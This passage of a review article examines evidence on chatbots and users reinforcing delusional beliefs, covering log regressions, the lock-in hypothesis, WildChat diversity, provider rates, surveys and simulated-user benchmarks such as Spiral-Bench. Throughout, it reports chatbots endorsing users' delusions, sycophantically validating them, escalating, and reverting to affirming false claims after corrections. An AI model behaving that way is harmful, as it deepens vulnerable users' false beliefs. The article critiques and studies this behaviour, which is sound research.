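In the third row, the chatbot's total is half of 0.50 + 1. The man's total is half of 0 + 1, because his second message was an endorsement. In the fourth row, nothing new is added, so both totals halve.

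A pathway's strength can be misleading because even the most recent endorsement decays for one turn before it has any effect. With a half-life of 0.5 turns, a quarter of it is left by then. A pathway with a strength of 4 and that half-life adds 1 to the log-odds of the next message, 0.25 to the one after, and about 1.3 in total. A pathway with a strength of 1 and a half-life of 2.5 turns adds 0.76 to the next message but about 3.1 in total. A pathway with lower strength can therefore have more influence over a conversation, so each pathway's average contribution is more informative than its strength.

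### What Mehta and colleagues found

The researchers fitted the model with all four pathways and again without the chatbot's influence on the user. The full model fitted far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom, where any value above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level.

The statistic is large partly because there are so many messages. It equals twice the gain in log-likelihood, which is less than 0.01 for each of the roughly 200,000 user messages. That is around 2% of the initial uncertainty about whether a user's message will contain an endorsement. On average, knowing what the chatbot has written helps only a little in predicting the user's next message.

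The table gives each pathway's average contribution to the log-odds and the factor by which that contribution multiplies the odds. The last column shows how long a raised level of influence tends to last, measured in the affected speaker's messages.

| Pathway | Average contribution | 95% interval | Odds multiplied by | Messages for which it persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 1.5 | 9 |
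| User to self | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.63 | 1.5 | 10 |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.09 | 0.77 to 1.40 | 3.0 | 17 |

The chatbot's influence on itself is by far the largest. It multiplied the odds by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while no other pathway did so in more than 3.2% of the relevant messages. The user's influence on the chatbot comes in short, strong bursts. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off a delusional exchange and the chatbot then keeps it going. They argue that sycophancy, which they equate with reinforcement and mirroring, has received too much blame relative to the chatbot's self-consistency.

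That ranking depends partly on how often each party endorses a delusion. The running totals count endorsements, and the chatbot produced more than twice as many as the users. Self-consistency would therefore contribute more on average than entrenchment even if the two pathways had the same strength and half-life. Frequent endorsement is part of the problem, so this doesn't make the finding wrong, but the finding isn't evidence that a single chatbot message has an unusually strong effect on the next.

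### Other explanations for the same pattern

Mehta and colleagues rely on temporal dependence because an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. It is unclear how much of that dependence could arise without the user and chatbot influencing each other.

The most ordinary alternative explanation is a change of subject. Suppose that half of a person's conversations are about a cosmic theory, which the user and the chatbot each endorse in 50% of their messages. The other half are about subjects such as recipes and tax forms, and the judge finds an endorsement in 5% of each party's messages. Within a conversation, neither party's messages affect the other's. When the user's last message was not an endorsement, the user's next message will still be an endorsement 43% of the time if the chatbot's last message was one, and 15% of the time if it wasn't. The chatbot's message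 predicts the user's only because it indicates which kind of conversation they are having.

The model has a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Including the user's earlier messages accounts for some of the effect of the conversation's subject, but not all of it, especially near the start. Adding a baseline for each conversation would be the most useful single change.

A developing mania could also drive both the user's and the chatbot's messages over a longer period. If both endorse the user's beliefs more often in May than in March, the statistical model will count that clustering as influence between them, because it has one baseline for the user's whole log and no term for the date.

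The labelling could also inflate the apparent influence. The judge is given the three preceding messages and told to use them only to resolve ambiguity. A user's "exactly, go on" is ambiguous, and the judge may well label it an endorsement when it follows a delusional reply but not when it follows a recipe. The user's labels would then depend on the chatbot's messages even if the judge followed its instructions. Labelling a sample of messages both with and without context would measure this effect.

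The labels for the user are also less accurate than those for the chatbot. Because the equation for the user relies on these labels to control for the user's own history, it tends to attribute effects of that history to the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for errors in the labels.

Dohnány and colleagues' simulation and ordinary experience still make it likely that chatbots have some influence on users. But Mehta and colleagues compared only a model with the chatbot's influence and a model without it, and neither includes a topic, mood or illness that could affect both the user and the chatbot. A fairer comparison would add a third model in which a hidden state drives both.

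### Replaying the logs to other chatbots

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's half of the exchange without putting anyone at risk. *DelusionEval* tested other models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the donors. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The researchers scored the reply and then discarded it, so the next test again used the original text.

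In the original logs, 86.2% of the chatbot replies in these stretches contained delusional content, a category that includes sentience claims and metaphysical themes as well as endorsements. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. A change of model can't explain most of this drop, because GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies. The researchers chose these stretches because they contained harmful replies, and that alone makes new replies likely to look milder. For GPT-5.4, a later model, the figure was 15.6%, which is still a large improvement when compared with GPT-4o's 50.3%, the appropriate baseline, rather than the original 86.2%.

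The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. Adding 100 earlier messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and romantic or platonic attachment by about 6, after they controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Adding 350 earlier messages raised failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only stretches late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages to add, so the 30.0% and 41.1% figures may not describe the same stretches.

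Replaying the logs gives better evidence of cause than a regression on them, because the researchers chose the length of the history. The replays show that a long shared history makes a chatbot more likely to go along with a delusion, so the chatbot's side of the loop can strengthen as a conversation grows. The user's side remains untested because every user message in a replay is a response to what the original chatbot wrote, and nobody knows what the donor would have typed after a more sceptical reply.

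### Why the estimates don't extend to weeks

Mehta and colleagues reset every running total to zero when a new conversation begins, so their results are not evidence for or against carry-over between conversations. If the man with the water bill opens a new chat on Tuesday, his modeled chance of endorsing the theory in his first message is 12% again.

The estimated half-lives are also short, between 0.5 and 2.5 turns. Even at 2.5 turns, only 6% of a message's influence remains after ten turns. The persistence figures in the table, which reach 17 messages, are longer because they measure how long influence stays high as new endorsements keep arriving. Mehta and colleagues traced this persistence over at most 20 messages by one speaker, and only in conversations where at least one party had made three or more endorsements.

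Even within one long conversation, the model can't represent a belief that keeps growing. In the worked example, no running total can exceed 1, so the man's chance of endorsing the theory can't exceed 50%, however many times he and the chatbot repeat it. With the longest estimated half-life, a chatbot that endorsed the theory in every reply would bring its running total to 90% of the maximum within nine of the man's turns. Only a change in the baseline could produce a rise that continued for a month, and the model holds the baseline constant.

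ChatGPT users can return to the same conversation for weeks, and the one with 5,067 messages almost certainly took more than one sitting. The model treats a message sent at midnight and the next one at breakfast as neighbouring turns, with no extra fading for the hours between them. Some of its estimates may therefore combine a little carry-over between sessions with the effect of messages sent seconds apart.

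The logs contain signs of carry-over between conversations, which the model leaves out. Moore and colleagues describe users who worried about losing "their" chatbot and devised rituals and coded messages to bring it back in each new conversation. One asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". In such a case, the user carries the chatbot's stance into the new conversation, which therefore opens with an endorsement. A count would be needed to establish how common this was and whether belief grew from one conversation to the next.

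### What dates and a comparison group would add

Opening messages would be a good place to begin that count. The user writes the first message before the chatbot has replied in that conversation, so any endorsement in it must come from somewhere else, such as an earlier session. The 11 dated logs contain 4,528 conversations, and researchers could plot the share that open with an endorsement week by week. They could also replace the reset with a fraction to estimate:

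z at the start of a conversation = κ × z at the end of the last one

When κ = 0, this is the existing model. A value clearly above zero would indicate carry-over, and researchers could use timestamps to test whether κ shrinks as the gap between conversations grows. The public version of the data omits timestamps to protect the donors, so this work requires access to the original logs.

Carry-over of this kind could still come from an illness that lasts for weeks. To distinguish illness from the chatbot's influence, researchers need the chatbot's behaviour to change for reasons unrelated to the user, as it did in April 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports that OpenAI introduced memory across chats that month and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Most of the dated logs should cover that period, since each spans nearly a year or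 more and the donors uploaded them between September 2025 and January 2026. If users' opening messages became more delusional soon after the chatbot's replies did, in many logs at once, separate illnesses that happened to worsen at the same time would be a poor explanation. However, the two changes came too close together to separate their effects, and the sample of 11 people is small.

Of the 185 reports, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and these dates also tended to fall in the second and third quarters of 2025. Growing chatbot use could explain this, according to the analysis of these reports. Dated logs would be better evidence because they show how much each person used the chatbot before and after the harm began. They may also include a period when the person was healthy, since the median length of chatbot use in the reports was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was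 4, though these figures come from different subsets of people.

Logs from people who came to no harm are also missing. When two parties take turns on one subject, their messages will always predict each other to some extent, so a contribution of 0.38 from chatbot to user might be typical of any long conversation about physics or religion. A useful comparison group would have used the same models as heavily, in the same months and on similar subjects. Much weaker reinforcement in their logs would connect it with harm. If it were equally strong, something else would have to explain the donors' delusions, perhaps how often the chatbot endorsed them or the state the person was in.

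## Traces in large collections of ordinary conversations

Large collections of ordinary conversations come mostly from people who have reported no harm, so they could supply the comparison group that the donated logs lack. They could also reveal an effect too small to notice in any one person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) searched for such an effect in WildChat, a public collection.

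The lock-in hypothesis is that a feedback loop runs across successive versions of a model. Developers train a model on what people write, people adopt some of its ideas, and developers train the next version on what those people write. The loop ends in lock-in, where one set of beliefs dominates and the alternatives have faded. A belief loop between one user and one chatbot needs no retraining, so evidence for lock-in isn't necessarily evidence for that kind of loop.

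### How lock-in arises in the model

Everyone in the model tries to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new, noisy measurement. The chatbot pools everyone's current estimates and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. The chatbot gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

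People go wrong by treating the chatbot's report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They become too confident, and the chatbot then pools their inflated confidence. If each of N − 1 people holds one unit of confidence, the chatbot's report carries (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person takes a share λ₂ of that. After one round trip, a unit has become

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

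If this value is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while evidence grows only linearly, so errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything measured later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value in this case. Below 1, everyone reaches it. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model had no outside evidence, but this group fails above 1 even though it receives new evidence at every step.

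With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. With one person, λ₁ × λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one of the user and the chatbot would have to give more weight to the other's estimate than to its own. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about populations than about a lone user. It leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the chatbot has from elsewhere, both of which Qiu and colleagues expect to work against lock-in.

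They also ran a version in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Another copy played an expert, but its opinions came from the 100 simulated people. On all four topics, views on a scale from 0 to 1 converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, views started in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and clustered near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

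Convergence is unsurprising when everyone consults one source that has no information of its own. The move to an extreme is more interesting, because simple averaging would have left the group near the middle. But that move could reflect GPT-4.1 Nano's leanings, or the way another language model defined the ends of the scale.

### Diversity in WildChat

WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Qiu and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, and removed 97,809 that shared an opening with many others, most of which came from software using the site as a free service. They extracted 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from broad groups down to specific ideas, and concentrated on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure is equivalent to

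diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch containing both members of a randomly chosen pair. If T is a million, diversity is 1 when every pair's smallest shared branch is the whole tree, 0.5 when that branch has 1,000 concepts, and 0 when all the concepts are identical.

Because the formula averages T/B, a few close pairs can strongly affect the score. If 99% of pairs met only at the root and 1% were the same concept twice, diversity would be 0.33. A small group of people repeatedly asking about one thing could lower the score even if everyone else behaved the same as before.

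Qiu and colleagues looked for bends in the trend on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests the new version caused it. The trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts bent downward at all three switches. Other measures gave broadly similar results at two of them, but at the third only two of six measures showed a significant fall, and one tended towards a rise.

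Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly in conversations with GPT-4 but rose significantly in those with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell with both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise as people make better use of a versatile tool.

They then took the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures fell as users went through more version switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures use the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

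### Whether falling diversity means firmer beliefs

Counting concepts measures which subjects people discuss, not what they believe about them. The man with the water bill could go from suspicion to certainty while using the same few concepts throughout, and a hundred people who each became certain of a different theory could make the collection more diverse. Counting concepts also doesn't test any of the three conditions that *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) requires for a belief to count as offloaded onto a chatbot: the chatbot's output helped cause the belief, the person reasons or acts on it, and it lasts.

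Diversity can also fall because people use chatbots for different tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that in a later, larger release of WildChat, text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks by August 2024, while simple factual lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A gradual change like this wouldn't cause a sharp bend at a switch date, but a new version might if it is better at some tasks or refuses others, and people adjust what they ask within days. The switch dates therefore can't isolate the hypothesized effect of training on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

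A change in who uses a chatbot can look like a change in what people believe. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Changes in the user population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. WildChat is poorly suited to separating these two kinds of change because it identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share, and nearly 95% of users in the larger release have a single conversation.

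*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) has better data for this purpose. The researchers paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them, which produced 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Donors had been active for an average of 714 days. Their topics became more varied over time, the opposite of what one would expect from lock-in, though topics are a coarser measure than concepts.

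Other changes are consistent with ChatGPT having a growing influence on donors. The share of conversations in which the donor followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%. But following a suggestion may just mean accepting an offer to make a table, and longer conversations contain more offers.

These 300 histories come close to the comparison group that research on delusional spirals needs. The donors were heavy users who weren't recruited because of harm, and their files include dates and model names. Researchers could apply the same labels for endorsement and fit the same model of mutual influence. They would have to work with Karnam and colleagues to do so, because the team doesn't share the data and will delete it within three years of finishing the project.

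### Rates published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Providers have far more conversations than any outside researcher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and rated their "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

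| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | All messages | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |

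OpenAI's 0.07% and Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% aren't comparable. OpenAI counts people based on what they write, regardless of ChatGPT's replies, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations based on what Claude writes.

Neither source follows users over time. OpenAI's weekly 0.07% could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.07% of a constant group of users show signs within a year, if the same people do so every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do so each week. Belief loops lasting months would look more like the first case and brief crises more like the second, so even the share of flagged users who were also flagged a month earlier would help distinguish them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gives no new rate.

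Sharma and colleagues do offer evidence of escalation within conversations. They had language models summarise 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential in 132 groups, then code the summaries. In most groups, distortion grew as conversations went on, typically because users sought validation, received it and built on it, while outright fabrication was rare.

Coding a summary of many conversations is a crude way to establish the order of events, and Sharma and colleagues found that summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. However, the same method found mostly stable patterns when users asked Claude for moral verdicts or decisions, so it doesn't always find escalation. The severity ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that margin allows "moderate" to be confused with "severe", which could change the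 0.076% figure considerably.

To track changes over time, the researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. The people leaving feedback may have changed over the year, so this isn't evidence that anyone's beliefs grew stronger. Conversations with reality distortion potential also received more thumbs-up than average, which supports the claim that people tend to reward validation.

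### Surveys of chatbot use and unusual beliefs

Surveys can reach people who would not donate their chat logs. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, collected in July 2025. People who had used generative AI scored almost the same on a psychosis-risk questionnaire as non-users (13.9 and 13.1). Among the 846 users, 22.0% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those at low risk.

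Psychosis risk also correlated at 0.40 with a new 16-item scale of delusion-like experiences involving AI. For example, 17.8% of the elevated-risk group and 3.6% of the low-risk group said they had discovered hidden truths about the world through AI. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because both questionnaires ask about unusual experiences. The correlation was weaker within each of the two risk groups, at 0.28 and 0.11.

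*How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a global survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, gave the Peters Delusion Inventory to 1,055 people. Higher scores correlated with using AI to validate beliefs that friends and family had dismissed (0.37) and with hiding AI use from family and therapists (0.42). In the wider project, 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain of important beliefs and 4.8% said it made them doubt those beliefs, compared with 38.5% and 13.9% for social media.

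Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can show whether chatbot use or unusual beliefs came first. No published panel appears to measure both repeatedly in the same people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a panel with three waves, so such studies are feasible. Its statistical model fitted better once it linked each person's first and third answers directly, which suggests lasting differences between people. A panel on beliefs would also have to separate such differences from change. Effects may also be small, and detecting a correlation of 0.05 between chatbot use and later change in belief would take about 3,100 people who stayed to the end.

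### Following users without keeping their messages

A provider could follow beliefs over months without storing what people wrote about them. After each conversation, a model would record a code for the belief, how strongly the user's first message asserted it, how strongly the chatbot endorsed it, and the date. The provider would file this record under a random identifier and delete the text on its normal schedule. It could number each user's beliefs separately and keep a short description of each only until the study ended, which would let it recognise the same belief later without a shared list of beliefs.

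Hicke and Tomlinson have already done something similar for tasks and writing style. They worked with anonymised identifiers, had software remove personal details first, and published only averages over more than 200 users. Keeping labels would also help with deletion rules. Sharma and colleagues had to use feedback data for their historical analysis because ordinary Claude conversations aren't kept long enough. But labels are sensitive even without the text, because a series of rising scores on a persecutory belief is close to a medical record.

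*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI already carries some information about individual users between conversations for safety reasons. A model writes short notes, called "safety summaries", about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note can affect the next conversation.

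### Who gets flagged by mistake

Mistakes are a serious problem because the condition is rare. OpenAI notes that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of delusional users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) were delusional, it would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 50,000.

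If the errors were random, requiring a flag in three separate weeks would leave about 510 correct flags and 125 false ones, provided the real cases lasted that long. But many errors would recur for the same people every week. Sharma and colleagues' summary of grandiose spiritual claims includes prophets, shamans and people who consider themselves spiritually awakened, all of whom some religious communities recognise. Their classifier for users who treat Claude as an authority also picked up conversations in which the user played the master, and computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

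Tracking changes in a user's score, rather than how high it is, would avoid wrongly flagging many religious users, because someone who writes about prophecy every week has a high but steady score. It could still wrongly flag a novelist whose narrator grows more paranoid with each chapter, or a woman whose former partner really is stalking her, since her messages would become more certain as she gathered evidence. If the chatbot then treated her account as a symptom, it could discourage her from going to the police.

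A study that reports only averages can correct for such errors by having people check a sample of flags. A provider that acts on individual flags can't undo its errors as easily, and users are wary of intervention in their own crises. In CIP's survey, 30.1% wanted a human to review the conversation and reach out if a friend was in crisis. For a crisis of their own, 38.9% preferred a simple referral to a hotline, and 12.9% wanted the company to do nothing.

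## Tests with simulated users

Researchers can have a language model play the user, which lets them hold the same kind of conversation with any chatbot as often as they like. They can't ethically try to make a real person delusional, and a donated log shows only how one person's conversation with one chatbot went. To run a test, they write a persona and an opening message. The simulated user sends the message, the chatbot being tested replies, and the two alternate for a fixed number of turns. An LLM judge then scores the chatbot's messages against a rubric. Unlike the user in Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian simulation, which follows a formula, this simulated user responds to the wording of each reply, but no one can write down a rule for how it does so.

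### Spiral-Bench

Sam Paech, an independent AI researcher, published Spiral-Bench in the summer of 2025. The test has 30 opening messages in six categories, including mania and psychosis, conspiracies, and AI consciousness. Kimi K2, an openly available language model, plays the user in conversations with 20 messages from each side. GPT-5 then scores every chatbot reply for nine behaviours. Four are protective: pushing back, calming things down, steering to safer subjects and suggesting outside help. The other five are sycophancy, escalation, claims of consciousness, harmful advice and delusion reinforcement, which covers both endorsing a delusional premise and introducing pseudoscience.

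The Decoder reported launch scores above 86 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. These models are now old, and a total score can't show drift.

Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" under instructions to "allow yourself to be led into delusional thinking" without being "the primary instigator". This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot will lead a user into delusion, but a simulated user that becomes deluded during the test is following its instructions.

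### The ChatGPT website and the API

Most automated tests reach a model through an API, which lets software send it messages directly. People mostly use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether the difference matters. They ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted the messages in by hand. This gave 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

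Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight of the nine behaviours, leaving out claims of consciousness. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per reply, based on the human graders' ratings.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
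| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the product people were using, so an API test would have overstated the product's danger. The gap in harmful behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-5, the gap in harmful behaviour could easily be due to chance, and the gap in protective behaviour is borderline.

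The models also differed in timing, which the averages don't show. On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose belief is getting stronger. For delusion reinforcement and escalation, the two models were close for the first few turns and then diverged sharply in the second half, so a five-turn test might have rated them equally safe. One research assistant described a GPT-4o conversation that calmed the user and recommended professional help for five turns, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about turn 7.

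If a user and a chatbot were reinforcing each other's beliefs, the chatbot's messages would show a late rise like this one. But Kirgis and colleagues graded only the chatbot's messages, so they can't say whether GPT-4o was following a user who had become more extreme or building on its own earlier replies.

They also compared their API results from October 2025 with Paech's from August, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5's grades. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October, it showed far more protective behaviour. A change in the simulated user or the judge could produce this reversal, but GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change to the GPT-5 endpoint is the more likely cause. The August result seems to conflict with GPT-5's high launch score, but the two may come from different versions, since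 OpenAI offers the model behind its chat product separately from the one most businesses use.

### Users simulated from Reddit histories

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based each simulated user on a real person's posts, whereas Kimi K2's seeker is an invented character. They found 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. For comparison, they chose people who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering but never in the mental health forums.

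The two groups could differ in many ways besides delusions. To reduce these differences, Shimgekar and colleagues estimated each person's probability of belonging to the first group (the propensity score) from their number of posts, vocabulary and subject matter. They sorted everyone into seven bands by this score, dropped one band with too few comparison users, and compared people within each of the other six. The average gap between the groups on these characteristics fell from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations.

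GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then played each person, with five of that person's posts as examples of style. It talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 and with two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. GPT-5-nano's messages resembled the person's own posts more than those of a random person in the same band (correlations of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.70). So the imitation of style works, but this check doesn't show whether the simulated user changes its mind when the real person would.

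The outcome measure was DelusionScore, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a message belongs with the delusion-related posts. The researchers took 1,500 posts from each set of forums, converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier was right about 93% of the time on posts it had not seen. But those posts were labelled only by the forum they came from, and when two people read 100 posts, their judgements matched the forum labels for 80. On messages from the simulated conversations, DelusionScore and human ratings fell in the same one of five levels 76% of the time.

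In the delusion group, DelusionScore rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn, depending on the chatbot, while in the comparison group it fell by 0.012 to 0.014. The rise can't have been steady, and most of it must have come early. With GPT-5, the average score was 0.75 and the slope was 0.021, so a straight line would run from 0.40 at the start to 1.10 at the end, above the scale's maximum of 1.

The style examples alone might also produce an early rise followed by a plateau. GPT-5-nano receives the same five posts every time it writes, so its messages may settle at the level of those posts whatever the chatbot replies. That would raise the score for someone who posts about paranoia and lower it for someone who posts about cooking. The slopes were nearly the same for GPT-5 and for two far weaker chatbots, which fits this explanation.

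Part of the rise also seems to come from changes of subject. Shimgekar and colleagues divided the conversations into 11 themes, such as surveillance, grandiosity and doubts about reality. With GPT-5, the slope within each theme was between 0.006 and 0.013, compared with 0.021 overall. If they calculated both kinds of slope in the same way, the difference must come from conversations moving towards higher-scoring themes, which would account for more than a third of the rise.

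The study's last experiment is stronger evidence. Before each reply, the chatbot received the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and an instruction to respond accordingly. The slope in the delusion group became negative with all three chatbots, between −0.017 and −0.019. The simulated users and their style examples were the same as before, so the chatbot's replies must have caused the change.

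It is less clear what the replies changed. In one example, a user believes that a forum's moderators are targeting them. Without the score, the chatbot asks about "other patterns" that suggest this. With the score, it says that it can't confirm the moderators' intentions and offers to explain how moderation works or help with an appeal. The second reply is better, but a conversation about appeals would lower DelusionScore even if the user remained just as suspicious. The words "delusion score" may also have made the chatbot more cautious, regardless of the number. Giving it a random score would test this.

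### Corrections that wear off

A lighter intervention than a warning before every reply might work as well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented a pilot study, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It compared three policies, in which the chatbot received repeated grounding prompts during the conversation, a single safety framing, or neither. Each of nine personas had one 12-turn conversation under each policy. Two OpenAI models scored every conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported beliefs.

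Repeated grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The reported p-value of 0.0078 implies that the score fell for eight of the nine personas. Repeated grounding and the single framing differed by only 0.03 points (interval −0.20 to 0.18), so any advantage of repeating the prompts was probably small over 12 turns. Each conversation got a single score, so the results don't show whether grounding slowed the chatbot's drift or just made it more cautious from the first reply. The judges didn't see the intervention prompts, but they may have reacted to a cautious style, because a simple classifier identified the policy from the chatbot's wording in 55.6% of conversations, compared with 33.3% by chance.

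Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had less success with single corrections. Luthra tried three on small or inexpensive models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5: telling the chatbot at turn 4 to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess itself partway through. All three produced explicit pushback, but the chatbot was affirming the original claim again within a few turns of the simulated user returning to it.

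Timing might explain the difference between the two results. Luthra's corrections came after the chatbot had already validated the user. If Liu and colleagues' framing came at the start, there was no earlier validation to overcome. Luthra suspects that a chatbot's own validating replies make it more likely to agree again. This wasn't tested directly, but it fits the strong self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues found in real logs. Researchers could test it by giving the same correction at turns 1, 4 and 8, or by replacing the chatbot's replies before turn 4 with sceptical ones.

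The chatbot criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them on their own, so ignorance doesn't explain the relapse. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, found something similar with a simulated user who is wrong and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. In models whose written reasoning Huang could read, the reasoning often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded to the user. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with concessions in Huang's tests, but removing emotional content had no clear effect in Luthra's. Luthra's result comes from a small sample on one model.

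Huang also found that longer conversations produced more collapses in every model. This could happen without drift, because a longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to give way. Suppose a chatbot has a constant 3% chance of giving way at each turn, and a conversation counts as collapsed from the first time it does. Then 14% of conversations will have collapsed by turn 5 and 53% by turn 25. The results would show drift only if the chance of giving way rose in later turns among conversations that had not yet collapsed.

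404 Media describes tests of five models in conversations with an apparently delusional user. The safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversations went on, so longer conversations don't make every chatbot worse.

### Whether any test covers several sessions

All of these tests simulate a single session. The Spiral-Bench instructions tell the simulated user to treat the conversation as "all happening in one sitting", and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

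BeliefShift, the benchmark by Myakala and colleagues, divides each user history into an average of 28 sessions, separated by simulated gaps of at least a day. Annotators wrote 40% of the histories, and a language model generated the rest. Every history starts from a profile of the user's views on health, politics, personal values or products. A schedule then determines whether, in each session, the user's view stays the same, changes because of new evidence, contradicts something the user said earlier, or comes under pressure without new evidence.

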